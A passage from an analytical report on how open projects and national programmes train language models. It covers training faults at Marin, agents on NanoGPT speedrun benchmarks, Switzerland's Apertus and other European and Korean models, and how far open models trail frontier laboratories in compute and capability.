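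Two more faults turned up in the last stage. The model scored 22 points below the weakest comparison model on the GSM8K mathematics test. The cause, according to Marin's retrospective, was leaked test questions in the training data. Leaked questions normally raise scores, but these were in a different format from the standard test, and training on them made the model worse at the standard format.

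The other fault was in how the software shuffled documents. To save memory, it moved a fixed distance through the corpus for each pick. With a distance of 3, the first 1,000 picks from a list of a million documents all come from the first 3,000, which may share a source. The team became suspicious when the training loss shifted to a new level while the loss on held-out text stayed the same.

It repeated the whole stage with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics text. The discarded attempt had used 1.07 trillion tokens and, by the rule of six, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is around four-fifths of the computation used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model.

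### Looking for faults before launch

Before Marin's 535-billion-parameter run, Dial worried most about problems that nobody on the team had thought of. The team ran the new hardware as much as it could in the month before launch. Dial also recommends looking through many plots by hand without searching for anything in particular.

One problem was in the layer that produces the token probabilities. In about one run in ten, the norm (overall size) of that layer's parameters would collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps because of a numerical error in a calculation split across chips. A single test of 1,000 steps would have had only about a 1% chance of showing the fault. The full run took about 390,000 steps, so it could have hit the fault about 40 times if it had been one of the affected runs.

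Another problem was in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In a small test model at the planned learning rate, the embedding's largest gradient spike was about 6 times the median gradient, which looked harmless. But the largest spike was 60 times the median when the learning rate was 20% higher, and about 700 times when it was 40% higher, so the planned rate was close to failure. The team stopped using its new optimizer for the embedding, which solved the problem.

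A newcomer can copy both fixes from Marin's public code. It is harder to copy the habit of testing a working setting by pushing it until it fails, although Dial has now written that down too.

The preparation seems to have worked. Hall writes that the system recovers from hardware failures by itself and that the engineers never needed a pager. The project barely slowed down even though he was on holiday and then ill for much of the preparation. Marin could not have managed that a year earlier, when it had one full-time employee.

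### Does know-how decide who can train a model?

Laboratories pay for experience. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. These offers don't show that newcomers can't learn to train models. If a company spends $10 billion on chips, a training recipe that is 1% more efficient is worth $100 million to it. People who move between laboratories also know the results of unpublished experiments, which are secrets more than skills.

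Some teams have plenty of chips and still produce weak models. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, although few companies had more hardware or more practice at running it. An inability to keep chips working was evidently not the problem. Hugging Face's training playbook describes a smaller case, in which a group gets 100 H100s for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and ends up with a model nobody uses. That is about 216,000 GPU-hours, enough to pretrain a model like the smaller Olmo 3. The playbook attributes the failure to the lack of a clear purpose and says many projects fail because someone decided to train a model they didn't need.

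However, much of this once-unwritten knowledge is now in playbooks, public logs and courses. At a course run by Argonne National Laboratory in August 2026, Foreman (2026) taught people who knew supercomputers but might be new to language models. He planned to spend about 30 minutes on starting a training run and 60 on keeping it running.

Small teams also succeed. The playbook suggests that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. Marin's 32-billion-parameter base model tied with Olmo 3's in win rate on Marin's own set of tests, though Olmo was clearly better at mathematics and code. The Google Open Source Blog post presents this as evidence that good tools let tiny teams do serious work. Hall remembers the run as barely finishing, and concluded that one full-time person was not enough. Both can be right, since the model was good but one more bad week might have made the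 run fail.

None of these large runs would pass Collins's strict test of working from written sources alone. BLOOM's team had help from Nvidia and Microsoft, Marin got tips from other laboratories, and Google's engineers could consult Ai2's staff when they retrained Olmo 3. Learners working at the scale of nanochat probably pass the test routinely.

So inexperience seems to increase the computing a team needs more than it prevents the team from training a model. Hugging Face lost about 9% of SmolLM3's planned training to the restart, and Marin's discarded last stage was equal to about 17% of the finished model's training. A first-time team will probably lose more. A government or company that can pay for several attempts will probably learn what it needs, while a university group with one three-month reservation may run out of time. Hugging Face adds that a team that trains a model every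 quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year.

### Can AI agents supply the experience?

If AI agents could do this work, a newcomer would need less experience. Most public tests of this ability use the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model as fast as possible.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, in 19 separate tasks. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

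score = (old time − agent's time) ÷ (old time − new record)

If people cut the time from 300 seconds to 280 and the agent cuts it to 290, the agent scores 50%. Without hints, every agent averaged under 20%. OpenAI's o3-mini got the best result, 46%, when it was given pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining each change. When it had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third, evidently because small errors in its code piled up.

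Those models are now very old. In March 2026, Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat for two days. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 helpful changes (Fortune, 2026). The changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, cutting the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (gu-log, *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?*, 2026). This 11% reduction is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully by hand.

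People still set most speedrun records. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, counts 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. According to the site 4o4-ai, the official history credited four records to AI agents as of April.

Agents have done better on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and mainly allows changes to the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in the spring. At one point people overtook them. According to Bakouch's *the era of (auto) research* (2026), the company restarted its agents from the latest human records a day or two before publishing the results, and the agents improved on those records. At publication, the best agent held the record at 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for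 the human baseline. The two agents used about 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost over $40,000 even at the price of the older H100.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers the larger experiment that produced the 82% result mentioned earlier. Claude Fable 5 cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a claimed human record of 2,600. Persistence mattered, since Prime Intellect's leaderboard shows that the model made about half of this gain on the first day, reaching 3,010 steps, and needed more than a week for the rest. According to a summary by Plushcap, the leading models mostly found known techniques rather than fundamentally new ones.

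Agents in Intology's *NanoGPT-Bench* recovered only 9.3% of human progress. They spent most of their computation on tuning settings and rarely tried new algorithms. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap from 82%. Tuning helps much more when the optimizer is most of what an agent is allowed to change than when progress depends on new architectures and faster code.

Agents can therefore already take over some of the work of choosing and running small experiments, provided someone pays for the chips. These contests provide much less evidence about whether agents can run a large cluster. In the speedrun, an agent gets a reliable score within minutes and can try again hundreds of times. The SmolLM3 team had only one run, and its loss curve looked normal. They saw a sign of trouble only after two days, when somebody thought to compare the new model with an old one.

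## How do countries use open software to build their own models?

Several governments now pay for national language models, and many of these projects start from free software. Researchers in Switzerland used a modified copy of Nvidia's Megatron to train Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters. The Latvian company Tilde trained TildeOpen with GPT-NeoX on a European supercomputer.

Countries build their own models partly because commercial models often work poorly in languages with few speakers. They also want control. An agency that runs a model on its own machines can keep confidential documents there, and no foreign supplier can withdraw the model. Training a model also gives local engineers practice, and some governments hope it will help create an AI industry. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, argues that building a model gives a state much more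 autonomy than buying a service, but requires a rare combination of skills.

### What Apertus borrowed

EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Apertus*, shows that the team borrowed something at every layer:

| Layer | Borrowed | Added |
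|---|---|---|
| Framework | Nvidia's Megatron-LM | A new activation function and optimizer |
| Tokenizer | The one from Mistral's Nemo model | 47 special tokens for code and mathematics |
| Pretraining text | FineWeb, FineWeb-2, DCLM and other public corpora | Filters for opt-outs, personal data and toxic text |
| Post-training | Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, as a judge of answers | A charter of Swiss values, and data in 149 languages |
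| Evaluation | EleutherAI's testing software | A test of knowledge about Switzerland |

The charter has 11 principles for answering controversial questions. The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The team then used Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model, to score how well Apertus's answers followed the charter, and used those scores to train Apertus.

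Open releases also helped the team test its design. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text used to train OLMo 2, in the same order, and reached the same loss with 30% fewer tokens.

### Fitting the run to a public supercomputer

The team trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps, the CSCS supercomputer. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens per second, which is an MFU of about 30% by the rule of six. At that speed, the run takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million the team reports.

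Renting H100s for 6 million GPU-hours would cost about $18 million at the November 2026 price. The team thinks a repeat would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which would raise the cost to about $26 million. Switzerland contributed mostly computing time. According to EPFL's *Apertus* page, the investment was over 10 million GPU-hours, including research on other models.

Megatron was free, but making it run reliably on Alps took months of specialist work. The machine serves many sciences, and nobody had trained a model of this size on it before. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe faults in almost every layer beneath the framework:

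- A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing machines. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version approved for Alps still had it, so the engineers built a workaround into Nvidia's driver.
- The operating system stored copies of files in the GPUs' memory, and training ran out of space.
- Small control messages got stuck behind other traffic on the network, which slowed large runs.
- Other scientists' jobs slowed down the shared storage, so the engineers moved the training text to faster drives.

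Converting the corpus to tokens also made the shared file system less available to other users. When the team downloaded websites' crawling rules, internet providers raised alerts because the traffic looked like an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research projects would have lost access to outside services.

Once these problems were under control, training was very stable, with no major loss spikes. Late in the run, the team tried 8-bit arithmetic, which raised speed by 26%. But the loss jumped after about 300 billion tokens, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint.

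Some supercomputers use AMD chips, which can't run code written for Nvidia's CUDA software. PyTorch hides most of the difference, but frameworks also contain routines hand-written for speed, which someone has to port and test. In a European Commission competition, Tilde won 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. Tilde maintained its own branch of GPT-NeoX and used 768 of LUMI's AMD chips.

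### Small languages, opt-outs and personal data

A tokenizer built mainly for English cuts Latvian words into many short tokens, which makes training and using a model on Latvian text more expensive. The Apertus team compared four existing tokenizers on 55 languages and chose Mistral's because its token counts for the same text varied least between languages. Tilde built its own tokenizer, designed so that a text takes about the same number of tokens in each of its 34 languages.

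Apertus's training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. But the team could filter for quality in only the 20 non-English languages with the most text. For most of the 1,811 languages, Apertus was trained on only a small amount of unfiltered web text. Post-training covers less than a tenth of the languages.

The team also applied opt-outs retroactively. In January 2025, it checked the rules of up to two million large websites and, if a site blocked AI crawlers, deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English ones. The effect on quality could be disproportionately large if the removed sites were better than average. The team kept sites whose rules it couldn't retrieve. For privacy, it replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers in web text with markers.

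To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used Goldfish loss, a method that leaves about 2% of tokens out of the loss. The preceding 50 tokens determine which ones, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage repeats, and the model is never trained to predict them. As a test, the team put extracts from old books into the corpus up to 128 times each. The finished model could recite them no better than extracts it was not trained on.

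### How good is Apertus?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the base model with others, in percent:

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge, English) | 65.2 | 71.9 | 75.9 | 83.3 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge, 44 languages) | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect, several languages) | 69.8 | 60.1 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
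| Knowledge about Switzerland | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Apertus scored highest on XCOPA, but the American and Chinese models did better on a test of knowledge about Switzerland. Post-training raised Apertus's score on that test to 67.2, still below Llama 3.3 70B's 74.3. Apertus's clearest advantage was in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. When translating the standard written form into German, it scored 44.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 35.6 for Llama 3.3 70B.

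Opt-outs probably explain only part of the gap. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus base model beat the team's 8-billion-parameter one by less than 4 points on MMLU, and it improved less than expected in the last stage of pretraining. The team mainly suspects that the peak learning rate was too low. It was about a tenth of the smaller model's, although the larger model is only twice as wide. Marin's formula, made for a different optimizer, lowers the rate by only about a fifth for each doubling of width. The team says its tight schedule left no time for such experiments. The model was also weaker at mathematics because the team hadn't yet used reinforcement learning.

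The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the team continued pretraining the smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. The new version accepts images and reasons better. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports over four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and plans for version 2.0 in 2027. The canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's personal files, a task for which language coverage and local control matter more than programming skill.

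### Other European models

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Framework | Chips | FLOP, by the rule of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Modified Megatron | Nvidia | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | about 4 trillion | Modified Megatron | Nvidia | 5 × 10²³ |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 2 trillion | GPT-NeoX | AMD | 4 × 10²³ |
| Poro (Finland) | 34 billion | 1 trillion | Modified Megatron-DeepSpeed | AMD | 2 × 10²³ |

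EuroLLM, a project of European universities and companies, shows that a modest model can do well at translation. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares an updated 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on ten languages that are not official EU languages. EuroLLM was better at translating from English into six of them, including Norwegian, Ukrainian and Turkish, while Qwen was better for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic. Most of the differences were small. Qwen also needs less computation to run, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

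### South Korea's competition

South Korea provides chips and leaves companies to build the models. Its national project started with five teams in June 2025. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, the goal is to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

In August 2026 the government cut the startup Motif from its national AI model project, although Motif's model had the best benchmark results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The three remaining companies scored lower, with Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG AI Research at 31.

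The teams were scored out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' ratings, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. The best and worst teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks and 5 on users' ratings, so a team could lose its technical lead if users found its model less pleasant to use. Officials said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model was less usable.

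Each surviving team gets six months of GPU time worth about 40 billion won ($30 million). SK Telecom's model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. Marin's largest model has fewer parameters.

The Korean government expects to pick two finalists for its sovereign model project in February 2027, but it has also announced a separate and much larger programme. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that the state will invest 4.7 trillion won in the new programme and that companies must match this amount. The older project will shift towards industrial and other practical uses. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that it is unclear how the two will divide the work.

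### Train from scratch or adapt a foreign model?

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. *Open Llama2 Model for the Lithuanian Language* (2024) describes further training of Meta's Llama 2 on just eight H100 GPUs, first with Lithuanian web text and then with translated instructions. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adding Welsh to an open model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The developers mixed in material the model could already handle so it wouldn't lose its other skills.

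Finland has tried both approaches. Its first Poro model, trained from scratch, scored 44.3% on MMLU in the Apertus team's tests, compared with 63.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has a quarter as many parameters. For Poro 2, the developers continued training Llama 3.1 on 165 billion tokens of Finnish, English and code. By the rule of six, this continued training took about 4% as much computation for the 8-billion-parameter version as training the original Poro did. The developers found that version clearly better at Finnish than the Llama model it was built on.

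Apertus's lead over Llama in Romansh is inconclusive because the team compared it with an unmodified Llama. A fairer test would give Llama the same extra Romansh training. Later work on Apertus also suggests that a model can learn much of a small language after its first pretraining run. In October 2026, *Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* reported a marked improvement in Apertus's Romansh, to which the language's umbrella organization had contributed its translation system.

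The case for training from scratch is stronger when a government needs to know what went into the model. *Typhoon-S* (2026), which proposes a cheap post-training recipe for national models, defines a "sovereign setting" as one where developers control and understand the weights, the data and the training methods. An adapted Llama or Qwen doesn't meet this definition because its original training data isn't public, so a government can't find and remove copyrighted text in it.

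But not every country has to train a model from scratch to meet that standard. AI Singapore built a version of its SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data the base model had been trained on. Countries that adapt a fully open model get the right to inspect it without paying for pretraining, though they inherit the model's weaknesses.

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a usable model of its own for $8 million to $14 million on H100 GPUs. Such a model would not match the best ones, but the study argues that it would be good enough for many public services.

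### Are national models worth the money?

Critics object that countries are each paying for a weak model. The Apertus team's tests of small chat models give some support to this:

| Model | Main backers | MMLU | The same test in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | Italy | 30.7% | 28.5% |
| Teuken 7B | Germany | 49.0% | 39.9% |
| Salamandra 7B | Spain | 52.4% | 43.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | European Union | 58.4% | 52.0% |
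| Apertus 8B | Switzerland | 60.9% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 72.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba | 79.1% | 64.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. All five European models did worse than both foreign ones, even when tested across many languages, although Apertus came close to Llama in that multilingual comparison. The projects share some work. The Apertus team trained its model partly on instruction data from EuroLLM and hosted a meeting of open-model builders in September 2026. Still, five separate pretraining runs at this size are hard to justify on performance alone.

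Larger national models have drawn similar complaints. Some early users called Apertus "unusable", and an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Liip, a Zurich agency, had not used Apertus in any client project because it felt the model wasn't ready. In Liip's tests, even version 1.5 was worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to what the sources supported. Apertus also uses a large share of Switzerland's public computing time, which the project's community lead concedes is controversial.

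Project leader Imanol Schlag replies in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models" but about giving others a trustworthy base to build on. That is a fair answer for translation in Ticino, but it doesn't help a ministry that wants an agent to work through a complicated case. Artificialy says other open-weight models are still better at that kind of task. The team is trying to improve Apertus through real use, and Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Swiss company Proton will share feedback that its users volunteer.

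South Korea can't use the same defence, because it wants to compete with at least the leading Chinese open models. Free software also does little to make a country independent in hardware. Of the 4.7 trillion won in South Korea's new programme, 3.9 trillion, or 83%, is for 10,000 Nvidia chips. If its chip supply stops, a country can keep running a model it has already trained, but it would struggle to train the next one.

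## How far behind the leading laboratories are open projects?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to ten months. Fully open models trail open-weight models of similar size by roughly another year. The gap in training computation looks much larger. OpenAI's GPT-5 used perhaps 10 times as much computation as the largest fully open training run, and xAI's Grok 4 perhaps 80 times as much. Months of lag, ratios of computation and differences in test scores can each be a misleading measure of the gap.

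### The distance in computation

The Swiss model Apertus 70B used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training, the most of any fully open model. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model used less than half as much. Closed laboratories rarely publish such figures, so outsiders mostly rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Epoch lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known and finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

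Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These are its figures from May 2026:

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Compared with Apertus 70B | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 times | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 79 times | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 10 times | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 times | 141 |
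| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 times | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 times | 148 |

Epoch AI labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. If they are roughly right, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much as GPT-5 and still scored lower. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other laboratories had made.

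Open projects look worse in comparison with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot trained it with slightly less computation than the Swiss team used for Apertus, so computation can't explain why Apertus is weaker. Apertus scored below Meta's much older Llama 3.1 70B on most of the Swiss team's own tests.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this includes post-training. Most of these models therefore took less than 16 times as much computation as Apertus. The others may have taken more, and a commenter in the same discussion uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.

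### Experiments, and who has the chips

The final training run is often a small part of the computation a laboratory needs. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. On rented H100s at the November 2026 price and an MFU of 40%, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $205 million. If that run were 18% of the effort, the whole effort would cost about $1.1 billion.

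Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run took less computation than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more. An outsider who compared only the final runs would conclude that OpenAI had reduced its use of computation.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total capacity that five companies were using at the end of 2025, expressed as a number of H100s:

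| Developer | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Marin's 768 GB200 chips match about 1,900 H100s in arithmetic speed, and OpenAI had about 900 times that capacity. About half of OpenAI's capacity served customers in 2025, leaving around 450 times Marin's capacity for research and training.

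Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half. Open projects can't get most of the rest, because its owners have other uses for it or rent it out at market prices.

University researchers usually work at a far smaller scale. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics about their hardware and measured what such hardware could train. They found that four GPUs could repeat the training of EleutherAI's 1-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days. By the rule of six, that training run takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the Apertus run.

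Public programmes help a few groups do much more. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are each providing about half of the $152 million for a project that Ai2 leads with four universities. The project's cluster of B300 chips came online in May 2026. If Ai2 spent the whole sum on rented H100s, it could buy about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If 82% of that went to experiments, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would remain for final runs, which is twice the compute used to train Apertus but less than that used to train GPT-4.

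For comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company would spend $152 million in less than a day and a half, though some of that money goes toward serving customers.

### How many months behind?

Researchers measure the lag in time by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gave it a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind.

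Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of the gap. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public. Doubleword's *Prediction* uses 18 measures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Ability tested | Lag of open-weight models |
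|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
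| Doubleword | 18 measures | Just under 5 months |

Epoch AI's later figures come from tests of narrower abilities, so the rise from three months to seven is not a trend. Its two general estimates differ by only a month.

Fully open projects are further back. Feuer puts Marin's Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The upper end fits the release dates, since Snowball roughly matches GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released almost fifteen months earlier. The estimate is rough because the tests behind it couldn't reliably separate the two models.

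Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think gives a similar result. It roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, which had come out about eight months earlier.

Adding Snowball's lag to the four to seven months in most of the table puts it 13 to 22 months behind closed models. The real gap is probably larger, because Feuer compared Snowball with models of its own size, and the strongest open-weight models are many times bigger.

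### A short lag can hide a large difference in ability

In June 2026, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, so despite the short lag, a user choosing a model that month faced a nine-point difference.

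The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May amounted to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI has found that the best scores now rise almost twice as fast as they used to, so open developers who stay the same number of months behind fall further behind in ability.

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or by training on text that contains its questions. They can't easily do this with private questions, which probably explains part of the longer lag on private benchmarks. The private tests may also cover abilities that open-weight developers have neglected. Because the public and private tests differ, comparing their results can't separate these explanations.

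Public comparisons leave out the strongest closed models, which are unreleased. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, including three models it had not released. 机器之心 reports that internal models from September and November scored 181.8 and 186.3 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, while Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, scored 179.4. Anthropic was therefore at least two months ahead of its own products by early December. Companies that release open weights presumably hold back unfinished models too, while Marin shows its runs as they happen.

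Part of an open model's score can come from distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. OpenThoughts-Agent, for example, trained Qwen3 32B on GLM-4.7's attempts. A lag estimate counts the gain as progress by an open project, even though another company had already paid to develop the ability. Model-written text also enters pretraining through public corpora such as Nemotron-CC.

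Forecasts of the gap depend partly on whether open projects can keep training on the output of stronger models. If the owners of those models stopped outsiders from collecting it, some open projects would fall behind even with the same software and chips, and estimates based on benchmark scores can't show by how much. Using synthetic text doesn't by itself show that a project depends on another developer's models, because the leading laboratories also use it and can generate it with their own best models.

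### How much did free software contribute?

No published study seems to isolate the effect of free training frameworks on the gap between open projects and the leading laboratories. Research on algorithmic progress instead estimates how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this by putting models and tests on one scale, and its estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. These estimates can include the effects of better data, architectures and training methods. They don't capture a framework's speed, because a faster framework does the same number of operations in less time.

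The choice of models also affects such estimates. A month after Grok 4's release, GPT-5 beat it with about an eighth of the computation. Grok 4 was probably just inefficient, since methods are very unlikely to have improved eightfold in a month.

Individual experiments give some idea of what each factor is worth:

| Factor | Comparison | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Faster free framework | Olmo-core 3 and Ai2's earlier MoE code | 2.7 times in chip time |
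| Better architecture | Marin's MoE and dense recipes on TPUs | 3.6 times in training time |
| Better training text | A DCLM-Baseline model and Llama 2 7B | About 7 times in computation, with other differences |
| Cheaper chips | Puro-2B's own gaming cards and rented H200s | 2.7 times in cost, from prices and data sheets |
| Released weights | Adapting Llama 3.1 8B to Finnish and training the first Poro from scratch | About 25 times in computation |

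These savings have different baselines, so multiplying them would be meaningless. But reusing weights saves far more than a faster framework does. The framework's saving also looks larger because it is measured against Ai2's earlier code, which was slow at training MoE models. Leading laboratories presumably have efficient software already, so a good free framework only removes a disadvantage for open projects.

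The larger contribution of free software is probably the engineering work it saves a new team before its first run. Nobody has measured how many projects like Apertus would have failed or never started without it.

Published methods may also help small projects less than large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, an MoE design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A university that used such a method in a small run would get only a fraction of the benefit. Other methods help less at larger scales, such as Muon, whose advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew.

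### Is the distance growing or shrinking?

Coding gives the best evidence that open-weight models are catching up. Doubleword finds that their lag on Artificial Analysis's coding index fell from 15 months to one or two months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. By contrast, they say, nobody had used DeepSeek's earlier R1 model for economically valuable work.

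Anthropic's disclosure about computation also supports the optimists. If a laboratory can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a well-funded outsider doesn't need a training run as large as Grok 4's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. But he also says computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it.

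That qualification is central to the argument that the gap is growing. OpenAI's o3 had a slightly worse pretraining loss than GPT-4.5 but scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5. The difference came from reinforcement learning, where open projects have the least data and the least mature software. For this reason, Lambert expects complete post-training to become less accessible. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), he also says it isn't clear who will pay for the next generations of open models.

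Outside coding, the evidence that open models are catching up is weak. Doubleword's average lag has stayed almost flat because the lag grew moderately on most other measures. On the benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

Fully open projects have clearly fallen further behind in computation. From BLOOM in 2022 to Apertus in 2025, the computation used in the largest fully open run grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, as estimated by the rule of six. That is roughly half the rate at the frontier. No fully open run in 2026 was larger than Apertus, while Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

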